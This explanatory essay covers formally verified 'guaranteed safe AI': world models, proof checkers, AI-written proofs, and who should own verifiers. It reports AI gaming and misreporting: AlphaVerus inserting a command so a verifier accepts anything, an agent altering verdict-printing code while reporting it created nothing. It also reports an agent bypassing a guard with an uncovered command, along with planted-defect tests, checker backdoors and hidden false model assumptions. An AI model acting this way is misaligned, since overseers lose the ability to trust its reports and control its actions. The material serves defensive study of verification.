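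Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for example, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Ammann answers that models can often leave out fine detail, and cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but three imaginary springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that simplified physics can be useful. But Ammann concedes that the model has no certified error bound, which a guarantee needs, so Dickson's objection stands in this case.

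Dickson also argues that proofs about the world would need impossibly complete data on its current state. Scientists who mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, collected 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers, convincingly this time, that exact predictions need complete data but a proof may need only an upper limit. The town's engineers, for example, can put an upper limit on demand without knowing who is boiling a kettle.

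The two sides are furthest apart on biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should work only with a proof of safety. Dickson thinks that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for years, and Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests an over-approximation, which would model how every protein the virus can make interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the virus could get in. If no pair lets it in, it can't infect anyone. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

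The idea makes the task much smaller, but it needs a model of protein contact that never misses a way in. It also covers only one kind of harm, and Dickson points out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a simpler version, in which a biosafety board keeps a list of permitted sequences and the machine provably makes only those. That seems much more achievable, because the board judges which sequences to permit and the proof no longer has to include any biology.

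Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann's answer is the design in which the backup can always restore safety, a good answer for systems that have a safe state to return to. Grid operators can usually reach one by disconnecting some customers, but nobody can recall an organism after its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that good models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and an AI could do that only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is plausible, but people might still be unable to read and audit such a model. Causing damage may also take less knowledge than ruling it out, since an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every possible plan.

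Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope holds up best. Advocates discuss the approach's feasibility in closed, well-understood domains but argue for its importance by pointing to the dangers of general AI. Since Ammann claims the method only for well-understood domains, the case for it depends on an indirect benefit. Strong guarantees for many narrow systems, in power grids, water supplies and software, would leave a dangerous AI elsewhere with fewer targets.

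That benefit could be large, but only if someone builds models that are both sound and useful. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the whole programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised major projects so soon. A grid would be a fair place to settle the argument, because its operators have the records to test a model and would soon notice if the gatekeeper blocked everything.

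## Can AI systems write the proofs, checkers and models?

Formal verification by hand is slow. The developers of seL4 needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). A formal model of a national grid would have to cover power stations, weather and millions of customers, which is far more than people could model by hand. Guaranteed safe AI therefore probably depends on AI systems doing most of the modelling and verification.

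AI systems already do a lot of this work. In Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, mainly under one person's oversight. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform for it.

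But if an AI also writes the world model or the specification, a mistake in it can pass every later check. Suppose the AI that plans the town's battery use also wrote the town's model, and the model gives the solar panels a minimum output of 8 megawatts at every hour instead of only around noon. The plan to release 5 megawatts, which the gatekeeper used to reject, now passes, because the worst case in the model is 110 − 8 − 5 = 97 megawatts. On a winter evening the line could actually carry 105 megawatts. The error may be accidental, or the AI's training may have rewarded it for saving battery power, and the certificate would look the same either way.

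Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will catch whatever they make up. This seems right for proofs, apart from the kernel faults that AI has helped to find, but it doesn't apply to world models.

Ammann wants AI systems to assist experts and the results to stay open to human audit. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis, people and AI agents write models and specifications together, moving between plain language and formal mathematics. People then audit the specifications and assumptions, using software that shows them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The goal is for a small human team to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. This is still a research aim, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

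Under the thesis, AI does the hardest searching. For example, a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be too hard to find. An AI could instead learn a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number is lowest at the resting state and falls at every step from anywhere else, the system settles into that resting state. Finding such a function is hard, but a checker only has to confirm that the number falls at every step the world model allows.

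### Checkers that no human reviewed

Philipp tested how far AI authorship can go. AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code for a set of proof checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The design assumes that any agent may be wrong or may cheat to get a passing verdict. A model had already cheated in an earlier project, AlphaVerus, where it learned to insert a command that makes the verifier assume a falsehood and then accept anything.

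For each checker, the agents first specify in the proof assistant Isabelle which certificates are valid and prove that a checker following those rules is sound. Isabelle then generates a slow reference checker. Other agents write a fast checker in the programming language Rust and use Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Every certificate format has both checkers except the one for bit-level and floating-point arithmetic, which has only the Isabelle checker.

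Once reviewers approve a specification, the system freezes it so that the agents implementing it can't change it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence. Each product comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything its users still have to trust, and a tool compares the manifest with the code. Agents can't vouch for their own work, so a separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and runs all the tests again.

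Verus itself relies on the bug-prone solver Z3, so the agents modified Z3 to write certificates and gave these to the new checkers. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to Z3 for 20 Rust packages, including the three that contain the checkers. This took about as long as Verus's own verification. However, the other 17 packages were tutorial examples and small tests from the same group, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code.

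The project also covers answer-set programming, in which a user writes rules and a solver looks for solutions that obey them. Security researchers have used it to search for attacks on protocols, so "no solution" can mean that no attack exists within the limits of the search. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 solver runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and a human had to review only the specifications and their copies, about 5,100 lines. But users also have to trust up to 9,800 lines of other code, such as the programs that read input files and print verdicts, and no human read that code either. Philipp relies on second implementations and heavy testing for much of it.

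The agents' own tests often missed serious errors. One specification, which defines the language Verus uses for its proof obligations, failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' software had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer built a file containing a symbol that two parts of the system interpreted differently, and the system certified a false claim. All the agents used models from one family, so reviewers could have missed some of the same errors as the agents whose work they checked.

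### Attacks on the process

Philipp first tried to have AI agents deceive the system, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent had altered the function that prints the verdict, while its report stated that it had created nothing. The experiment then switched to a fixed list of planted defects:

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted before the fixes |
|---|---|---|
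| False certificate for a SAT problem | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation between Verus and its solver | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden command to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Tampering with the code that prints verdicts | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, including some of a kind that two widely used unverified checkers accept. The tools around them had six gaps. The protection for frozen specifications blocked changes made in an editor but not the same changes made with ordinary shell commands. The tool that looks for skipped proofs ignored some file types and missed commands split across two lines. Nothing detected empty tests, forced anyone to run the program that checks translations, or controlled what the verdict-printing code printed.

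After repairs, the system stopped every defect on the list. Since the repairs targeted those defects, this is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. The protections also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still switch them off deliberately. When a guard stopped one agent from deleting a leftover branch of the code, the agent tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, even though its task was legitimate.

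This suggests that a gatekeeper should put at least as much effort into file permissions, test scripts and output code as into the checker. It would be even better if someone outside the agents' reach controlled all three.

None of these protections would stop a backdoor that the specification permits. The specification for the SAT checker requires only soundness, so a checker would meet it even if a secret trigger made it reject valid proofs. In the town, whoever knew the trigger could force the battery onto its backup rule. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would also meet the specification. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but argues that only people reviewing the specification could catch them.

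### Proofs for everyday software

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported using Claude to prove properties of software that people already use. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs, which concern the compiled instructions for RISC-V processors. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version safe.

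Ordinary testing had missed some of the bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that fuzzers rarely test.

Each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. The project covers single-threaded, statically linked programs (those containing all the library code they need) in a modelled Linux environment. The specifications are also unusually easy to get right, because people had already written the fuzz tests and everybody agrees on what a crash is. A decompression library that returned the wrong file every time could still satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes.

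Readers can easily mistake a limited guarantee for a general one. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of one version of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes the result more narrowly, as strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

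### A proof that nobody has read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument, and the prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press (2026) that passing the computer check made the proof very likely to be right, but that understanding it would take further work.

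People could trust the proof within days because most of the checking didn't require them to read it. They did have to read the statement, which amounts to this:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and so on, so a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that didn't exclude those points would be false. An extra exception could make the statement true but much weaker than the real hypothesis.

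More than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that wrote a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. So neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of the theorem. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement carefully.

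Next, the community had to check that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not a different one with the same name. Volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. The checkers then worked from this exported file, so a malicious program in the original source could not interfere with them.

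In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorem and four more general ones depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran these checks using Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a poor basis for trust on its own, but Rubinstein published the scripts, and several other people did their own checks.

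Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several other checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, on the Japanese news page Head Topics, reports that con-leche took just over three minutes and nanoda about 28. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that using several kernels was especially useful here because some of the code skips the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, so the kernel was the only safeguard.

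Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, and it passed six proof-checking kernels. So an AI can also shorten what it wrote, although people are still far from understanding the argument. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with help from three companies' AI models still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

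This strongly supports letting AI write proofs, but it gives much weaker support for letting AI write specifications, because people had settled the specification in this example in advance.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Most software has no specification written beforehand. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* on companies that want AI to prove programs free of bugs, and points out that someone first has to define how the program should behave. Designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people start using a program.

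AI systems can draft these definitions. CLEVER, a benchmark in which they write formal specifications of programming problems, gives an idea of how often they get them right. Claude's specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8 percent of the problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. CLEVER's own scoring, which checks whether each specification is equivalent to a reference version, accepted 81.3 percent. Some of the gap may come from the scoring method or the references, so the true error rate is uncertain. Real projects usually have no reference version, so people can only argue about whether a specification is valid.

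Even the better figure leaves a problem for large systems. If each specification is right with probability 0.988 and errors are independent, the probability that a hundred of them are all right is:

0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

Specifications written by people have errors too. Philipp's reviewers found some in the published standard for SMT solvers. A misplaced parenthesis made one definition unreadable, and another, taken literally, gave different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

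Reviewers can look for a counterexample, a case that the specification accepts but people would reject. Suppose an AI's specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a program could return 1, 2 and still meet that requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In the zero-trust project, each counterexample became a permanent test case that the system must reject.

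Mutation testing produces such cases automatically. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, and the verifier tries to prove each changed version. If the sorting program drops its last item and still passes, the specification is too weak. In Philipp's project, verification rejected 396 of 492 changed programs. Many of the rest were harmless, such as those where the change only made a checker reject more proofs, but others exposed the fault that let a checker print "verified" after rejecting a proof. Mutation can also reveal gaps in ordinary tests. When a reviewer made 18 targeted changes to one trusted file reader, the agents' original tests missed 15, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

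People can also check whether a specification means what they think by comparing it with an existing program. The agents' definition of answer-set programming gave the same answers as an established solver on all 958 small programs tested. Such a comparison would catch a misunderstanding of the rules, unless the solver contained the same mistake.

Another method is to state the same requirement in an independent way and prove that the two statements are connected. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040:

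sum of the divisors of n < e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with earlier formal work, also yields this inequality, which readers can understand without knowing about the zeta function. If Mathlib's definition of zeta had been badly wrong, the step from the hypothesis to the inequality would probably have failed.

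### Why a world model is harder to review

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, though these rest on other definitions, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century. A formal version can also be checked against Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. A model of a power grid could contain thousands of assumptions about equipment, weather and people, and nobody has a reference version or an equivalent statement to compare it with.

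Two teams could write separate models and look for plans that are safe in one but not in the other. This would find many mistakes, but not anything both teams left out, and someone would still have to find out which model was right.

A dishonest author can hide a false assumption more easily in a large model. If a model has 5,000 assumptions, one of them deliberately false, and auditors have time to investigate 500 chosen at random, they have a 10 percent chance of picking the false one. If ten were false, the chance of picking at least one would be about 65 percent. Spot checks therefore work better against a careless AI, which may make many errors, than against a dishonest one that needs only a single error in its favour.

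Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on the assumptions that a proof uses. Lean already lists the axioms behind a theorem, and a similar tool could list the assumptions behind a battery plan. Auditors could also loosen each assumption in turn and see which proofs fail. If they lowered the panels' minimum output from 8 megawatts to zero, the proof for the 5-megawatt plan would fail. They would then know to check the 8-megawatt figure, and an engineer could tell them that it is wrong after sunset, when the panels produce no power.

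It would also help to keep the AI that writes the world model separate from the AI whose plans the model will be used to check, and to freeze the model before planning starts. Otherwise one system could create a loophole and use it later. Two copies of the same AI would be only weakly separated, since they might share errors and goals.

People who write models by hand also make mistakes, as the designers of the Wi-Fi proofs did, and AI agents can search for counterexamples at a scale no human team could match. So refusing all help from AI would probably make world models worse. It is more reasonable to object to letting the same AI decide what the model should cover. Loosening assumptions one by one finds only errors in what the model contains, so people still have to look for what it leaves out, such as the data centre.

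## Who would build and own the verifier and the world model?

Somebody has to decide what a world model covers, correct it when the world changes (when a data centre opens, for example), and pay for the work. Somebody also has to repair the checker for as long as anyone relies on it. Whoever controls the world model and the checker has a lot of influence over what the gatekeeper lets through. People who rely on the system should therefore ask what a builder would gain if a bad proof passed, and who could remove that builder.

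| Builder | Example | Main strength | What it gains if a bad proof passes | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Anthropic | Can write proofs and models on a huge scale | Its own AI gets to act, so it makes the sale | Its customers, if they can use the model without it |
| Commercial verification firm | Theorem | Can adapt its methods to one customer's system | A satisfied customer | Its customers |
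| State agency | ARIA | Can pay for work that has no market yet | A success to report | Ministers and Parliament |
| Non-profit laboratory | LawZero | Can pursue one line of research without shareholders | Apparent evidence for its method, which attracts funding | Its board, or funders who stop paying |
| Open-source commons | Lean | Can maintain one checker for everybody | Very little, though its donors may gain | Any users who can afford to maintain a copy |
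| International consortium | None yet | Could give rival states a say | Depends on the member, since each has its own industry | Its members, if they can agree |

AI developers are the most capable builders and have the most obvious conflict of interest. The conflict does little harm for proofs, because software the developer doesn't control can check them. For example, Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove properties of 123 software libraries and checked the proofs with Rocq, which neither company controls.

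World models have no such outside check. Suppose the firm that sells the town its battery AI also owns the town's world model. If the firm sets the ceiling on demand too high, the gatekeeper rejects useful plans, the town complains, and the firm corrects the figure. If it sets the ceiling too low, more plans pass and nobody complains until the line overloads. Even an honest firm would therefore correct a ceiling that is too high much faster than one that is too low.

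Investors have started to back specialist verification firms. Pramaana Labs, which does formal verification with Lean, launched in June 2026 with $27 million from Khosla Ventures, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. To build a world model, someone also has to find out how an industry works in practice. For Dalrymple's programme, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. A firm like HASH has less at stake in any one AI than the AI's developer does, but its customers will usually prefer a model under which their plans pass verification.

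### How the British programme changed course

ARIA originally planned to create a new builder with unusually strict rules through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple had sketched the idea behind the programme in 2022 as the Open Agency Architecture. AI systems would help people build a detailed model of the world, and people would verify an AI's plans in that model before using them. No single person would need to understand the whole model, but a group would understand it collectively, as scientists do existing science.

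Dalrymple kept this arrangement in the programme's 2024 thesis. AI "copilots" would draft models under the supervision of experts in each field, and teams of people would audit the results. The tools had to suit experts who weren't mathematicians. They also had to connect models from different fields because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

Dalrymple also had a diplomatic aim for the thesis, hoping to create a worldwide scientific consensus that it was feasible to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and profitable enough for rivals to agree to it. Dalrymple guessed that people expected the necessary research to take 30 years and the guarded systems to earn only 3 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn. In a simple game-theory model, rivals with those expectations have no reason to cooperate. A successful programme might change the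 expectations to 13 years and 6 percent. The rivals would then be in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too.

The programme would pay some teams to build an open-source toolkit for writing models and checking proofs, and others to apply it to problems such as balancing the grid. A single organisation would receive an £18 million grant to train the AI systems that help write the models, find the proofs and control the equipment. Dalrymple made this organisation's governance a central criterion for the grant because an AI that can meet any specification could be misused to meet a harmful one.

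The final call for proposals, which Dalrymple issued in June 2025, barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly. A company could set up an affiliated non-profit, but it needed its own legal structure and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. Applicants also needed world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders.

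Applicants could spend up to 40 pages on questions about the organisation and only 10 on the technical ones. They had to explain how they would make its non-profit status as permanent as possible, how they would choose and replace board members, and how they would stop a spin-off or an exclusive licence from separating the technology from its original mission. Dalrymple's team admitted that it didn't know which structure would work best, and warned that it might fund nobody.

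In the end it funded nobody. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasoning, which was that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the planned capabilities seemed likely to arrive anyway. Shortly before the October deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would probably reject every applicant. The CTO asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

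ARIA moved the £18 million into the toolkit. It also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. In its current call for more cybersecurity projects, Dalrymple's old programme promises that a separate team will attack each system the builders verify. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

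Dropping the organisation made sense for proofs, because any company's AI can serve as an untrusted prover. But the organisation would also have trained the AI that helps experts write world models. That help will now probably come from the companies whose AI the world models are supposed to restrain.

The cancellation also left the toolkit without a long-term maintainer. The organisation was due to start maintaining its code in the late summer of 2027, a few months before the programme ends. Under the revised thesis, the toolkit is open source or permissively licensed by default, while projects that apply it may keep sensitive or commercial parts private. An open licence allows anyone to repair a checker but doesn't oblige anyone to do it, and Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation, standards and governance after 2027 among the open questions.

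A research funder benefits from being able to redirect £18 million after a few conversations. That freedom would be worrying in an organisation that maintained the checker for a national grid, because the grid might need the checker for decades.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the original British programme, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a different kind of safeguard. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough to operate for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Philanthropic backers provided the money, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

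LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is meant to predict events without having goals of its own. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes how the training would achieve this. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it tries to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for the consequences of its answers, because rewarding consequences could teach it to manipulate people.

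As a guardrail, LawZero's Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. LawZero would therefore build both the world model and much of the verifier, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code couldn't confirm the estimates.

LawZero offers a mathematical argument for trusting the predictor. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give many dishonest answers in a coordinated way, and training doesn't push it to do so. Under the stated conditions, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. LawZero acknowledges that the argument covers only hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor. In the town, honest mistakes are a serious danger, because a predictor with no information about the data centre could approve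 the 15-megawatt plan without any dishonesty.

In late 2026 LawZero was still developing Scientist AI, but with far more funding. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

The new money from Canada and Germany makes LawZero's independence harder to judge. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but the two governments could soon provide most of its budget. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA, which sells chips to the large AI developers, has donated computing resources. Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs LawZero's board, which also includes the president of the Carnegie Endowment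 for International Peace. A board will find it hard to defy a funder it can't replace, though there is no sign that any funder has interfered.

LawZero is also the nearest thing to an international consortium, but two friendly states funding a laboratory is very different from rival states jointly owning a verifier. In February, Canada and Germany launched a technology alliance and named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the alliance is meant to strengthen sovereign AI capacity and reduce dependence on others' technology. Canada's AI minister welcomed the September funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Officials in Washington or Beijing might reasonably ask why they should accept the verdicts of a system built on those terms.

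A true consortium could answer that objection by giving rivals a vote, but it would probably be slow. If every member state had to approve a new kernel, a repair like Lean's one-hour fix for the Collatz bug might take months, and anyone could exploit the bug in the meantime.

### Lean's small steward

Lean already has many of the features that a shared checker would need. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) in July 2023. It is a non-profit under Convergent Research, which sets up organisations for single scientific projects. Lean FRO lists Convergent Research, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and the financier Alex Gerko as supporters. In 2025 Gerko gave $10 million, half to Lean FRO and half to a new initiative for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

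Companies that use Lean have begun to donate to Lean FRO too. Harmonic, which builds an AI prover, first donated in February 2026, and in July Amazon announced the largest single donation in the organization's history. De Moura also works for Amazon Web Services.

These donors have good reason to want a sound checker, since Amazon relies on Lean to verify some of its own software. But their interests could differ from the public's. A company that wants to prove things faster may prefer to fund new kernel features, and new features have introduced soundness bugs before.

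Users who disliked Lean FRO's decisions could copy the code and maintain their own version, or switch to one of the other checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena. Both options are realistic because a checker is small and nearly everyone needs it to do the same thing. Giving users a way to leave is also one reason for keeping the British toolkit open. Dalrymple hoped that many parties would eventually use the toolkit to verify whether AI systems comply with international norms, but they are unlikely to use software that only its owner can inspect.

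A world model would be harder to share than a verifier. Mathlib shows that a large community can maintain a common library of mathematics, but its theorems don't depend on changing facts about the world. A model of the electricity grid would need constant correction by people with access to the meters, for example when a new data centre opens. Publishing the whole model could also help someone attack the grid.

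### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Whoever builds the model, someone has to decide the limit on overloads separately. Raising it from 1 in 10,000 half hours to 1 in 5,000 would double the overloads the specification permits without invalidating any existing certificate. No proof can show that the change is acceptable to the people who live with the blackouts.

The British programme treats this question as a matter for public deliberation. In October 2024 Dalrymple offered £3.4 million for research on how to organise that deliberation, and the programme chose six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy.

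Dalrymple suggested adapting societal risk curves, which engineers use in nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A town might accept an accident with at least one death once in 1,000 years, but one with at least ten deaths only once in 100,000. The town's current specification can't express this preference, because it treats a brief overload at midnight the same as one that cuts off the hospital.

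The call also asked for bargaining methods to use when people's preferences conflict. The best-known method comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side estimates how much it would gain from every option compared with having no agreement, and the method picks the option with the largest product. With invented figures for the town, this gives:

| Option | Gain to households | Gain to the hospital | Product |
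|---|---|---|---|
| Two overloads a year, with low bills | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| One overload in ten years, with high bills | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| One overload a year, plus a generator for the hospital | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The method picks the generator. If the hospital doubled all its figures, every product would double and the choice would stay the same, so exaggerating this way wouldn't help. But the hospital could get a better deal by misstating what it would do without an agreement. Ammann also wants methods that work when information about people's preferences is incomplete or uncertain, as it usually is.

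Whoever draws up the list of options also influences the decision. If the battery company leaves out the generator, the town will have only two worse ones to choose from. The final decision should therefore rest with an elected council, or a regulator that answers to one, and residents should be able to add options. Councillors can choose between one overload a year and two without reading a proof, but engineers will have to tell them what each would cost.

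### Should different bodies own the parts?

Suppose one company sells the AI and also owns the checker, the world model and the specification. If the gatekeeper refuses a profitable plan, the company can get it approved by lowering the maximum demand assumed in the world model, relaxing the specification's limit on risk, or switching to a more lenient checker. If other bodies own those parts, the company has to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the plan to make any of these changes.

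Separate ownership also uses each builder's strengths. A commons can maintain the checker because its users all need much the same thing. The town's model should probably belong to the grid operator, which has the data and would have to deal with an overload. The council should own the specification. The AI's developer can supply the prover and help draft the model, but it shouldn't have the final say on what the model assumes. An outsider would still need to audit the operator's model, because the operator has its own interests, such as saving money on the battery.

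But dividing the parts among separate owners creates new places for errors. The owners could easily repeat the mistake behind the Wi-Fi flaw, where nobody had proved that two secure parts were secure together. The specification also depends on the terms the world model uses. If the operator builds a second power line, the council's rule about "the line" becomes ambiguous.

Changes would also take longer. When the data centre opens, the operator can immediately raise the ceiling on demand to 120 megawatts. But a higher ceiling drains the battery faster. The council may then have to choose between paying for a bigger battery and accepting more overloads, and councils rarely make such decisions quickly.

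After a blackout, each owner could blame the others. The checker's maintainers could show that the proof was valid, the operator could say that it had published its assumptions, and the council could say that it had only chosen a number. One body therefore has to be responsible for the whole guarantee, including how the parts fit together. In the town, this should be the grid operator, because it decides whether to connect the AI.

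Keeping the checker independent of the AI developer is easy, since good checkers already exist and work for any application. Keeping the world model out of the developer's control is much harder, because the developer may have the best tools for writing it. But it also matters most, since a checker can't detect a false assumption in the model. For a power grid, the extra cost and delay seem worth it. For a product that can do little damage, a company could reasonably own everything except the checker.

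Separate owners give much less protection if they all depend on the same funder. Amazon already donates to Lean FRO and employs Lean's chief architect. If a company in that position also sold the town its AI and paid for the operator's model, it could put pressure on every owner except the council, even though the parts would formally have different owners.

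## How have regulators checked proofs and models they did not build?

Dividing the parts among separate owners helps only if an outsider can check each owner's work. A regulator usually has to check work it did not do, with less expertise than the builder. Buyers of safety-critical electronics faced this problem in the 1980s, when a British ministry developed a microprocessor that was supposed to come with a mathematical proof. Aviation authorities now have detailed rules on how far an aircraft maker may rely on a verification tool.

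### The VIPER dispute

In 1986 an advisory council to the British Cabinet Office suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, recounts what happened to an early attempt. Three researchers at the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, designed a simple chip called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and reactor control. They described it at four levels of detail:

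1. The top level specifies what each instruction should do to the processor's registers and memory.
2. The major-state level breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory.
3. The block level describes the chip's main components and how each should behave.
4. The gate level gives the logic gates from which a manufacturer can make the chip.

If each level provably implements the one above, the gates carry out the instructions as specified. At the end of 1986 the team wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conform to the top-level specification. They also said in the paper that part of the chain of proofs was still unfinished, but the technical press reported that VIPER was mathematically proved free of design faults.

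Charter Technologies, a small English firm, bought a licence to develop and sell VIPER's prototyping system. In a 1988 advertisement, its managing director, Digby Dyke, claimed that VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip met it.

The ministry's researchers had meanwhile hired Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, to redo the upper part of the proof by machine. Cullyer had spent three weeks proving the link between the top two levels by hand. Cohn's machine proof took six months and more than a million steps, and it exposed mistakes in the major-state description. For example, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips didn't have these faults, because the major-state level existed only to help with the proof.

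NASA then paid Computational Logic, a Texan verification firm, for an outside review. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, describe how they studied the technical documents, interviewed the designers and the Cambridge consultants, and examined the chain link by link:

| Link | Work done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
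| Top level to major-state level | A complete machine-checked proof | Any proof from the major-state level down to the blocks |
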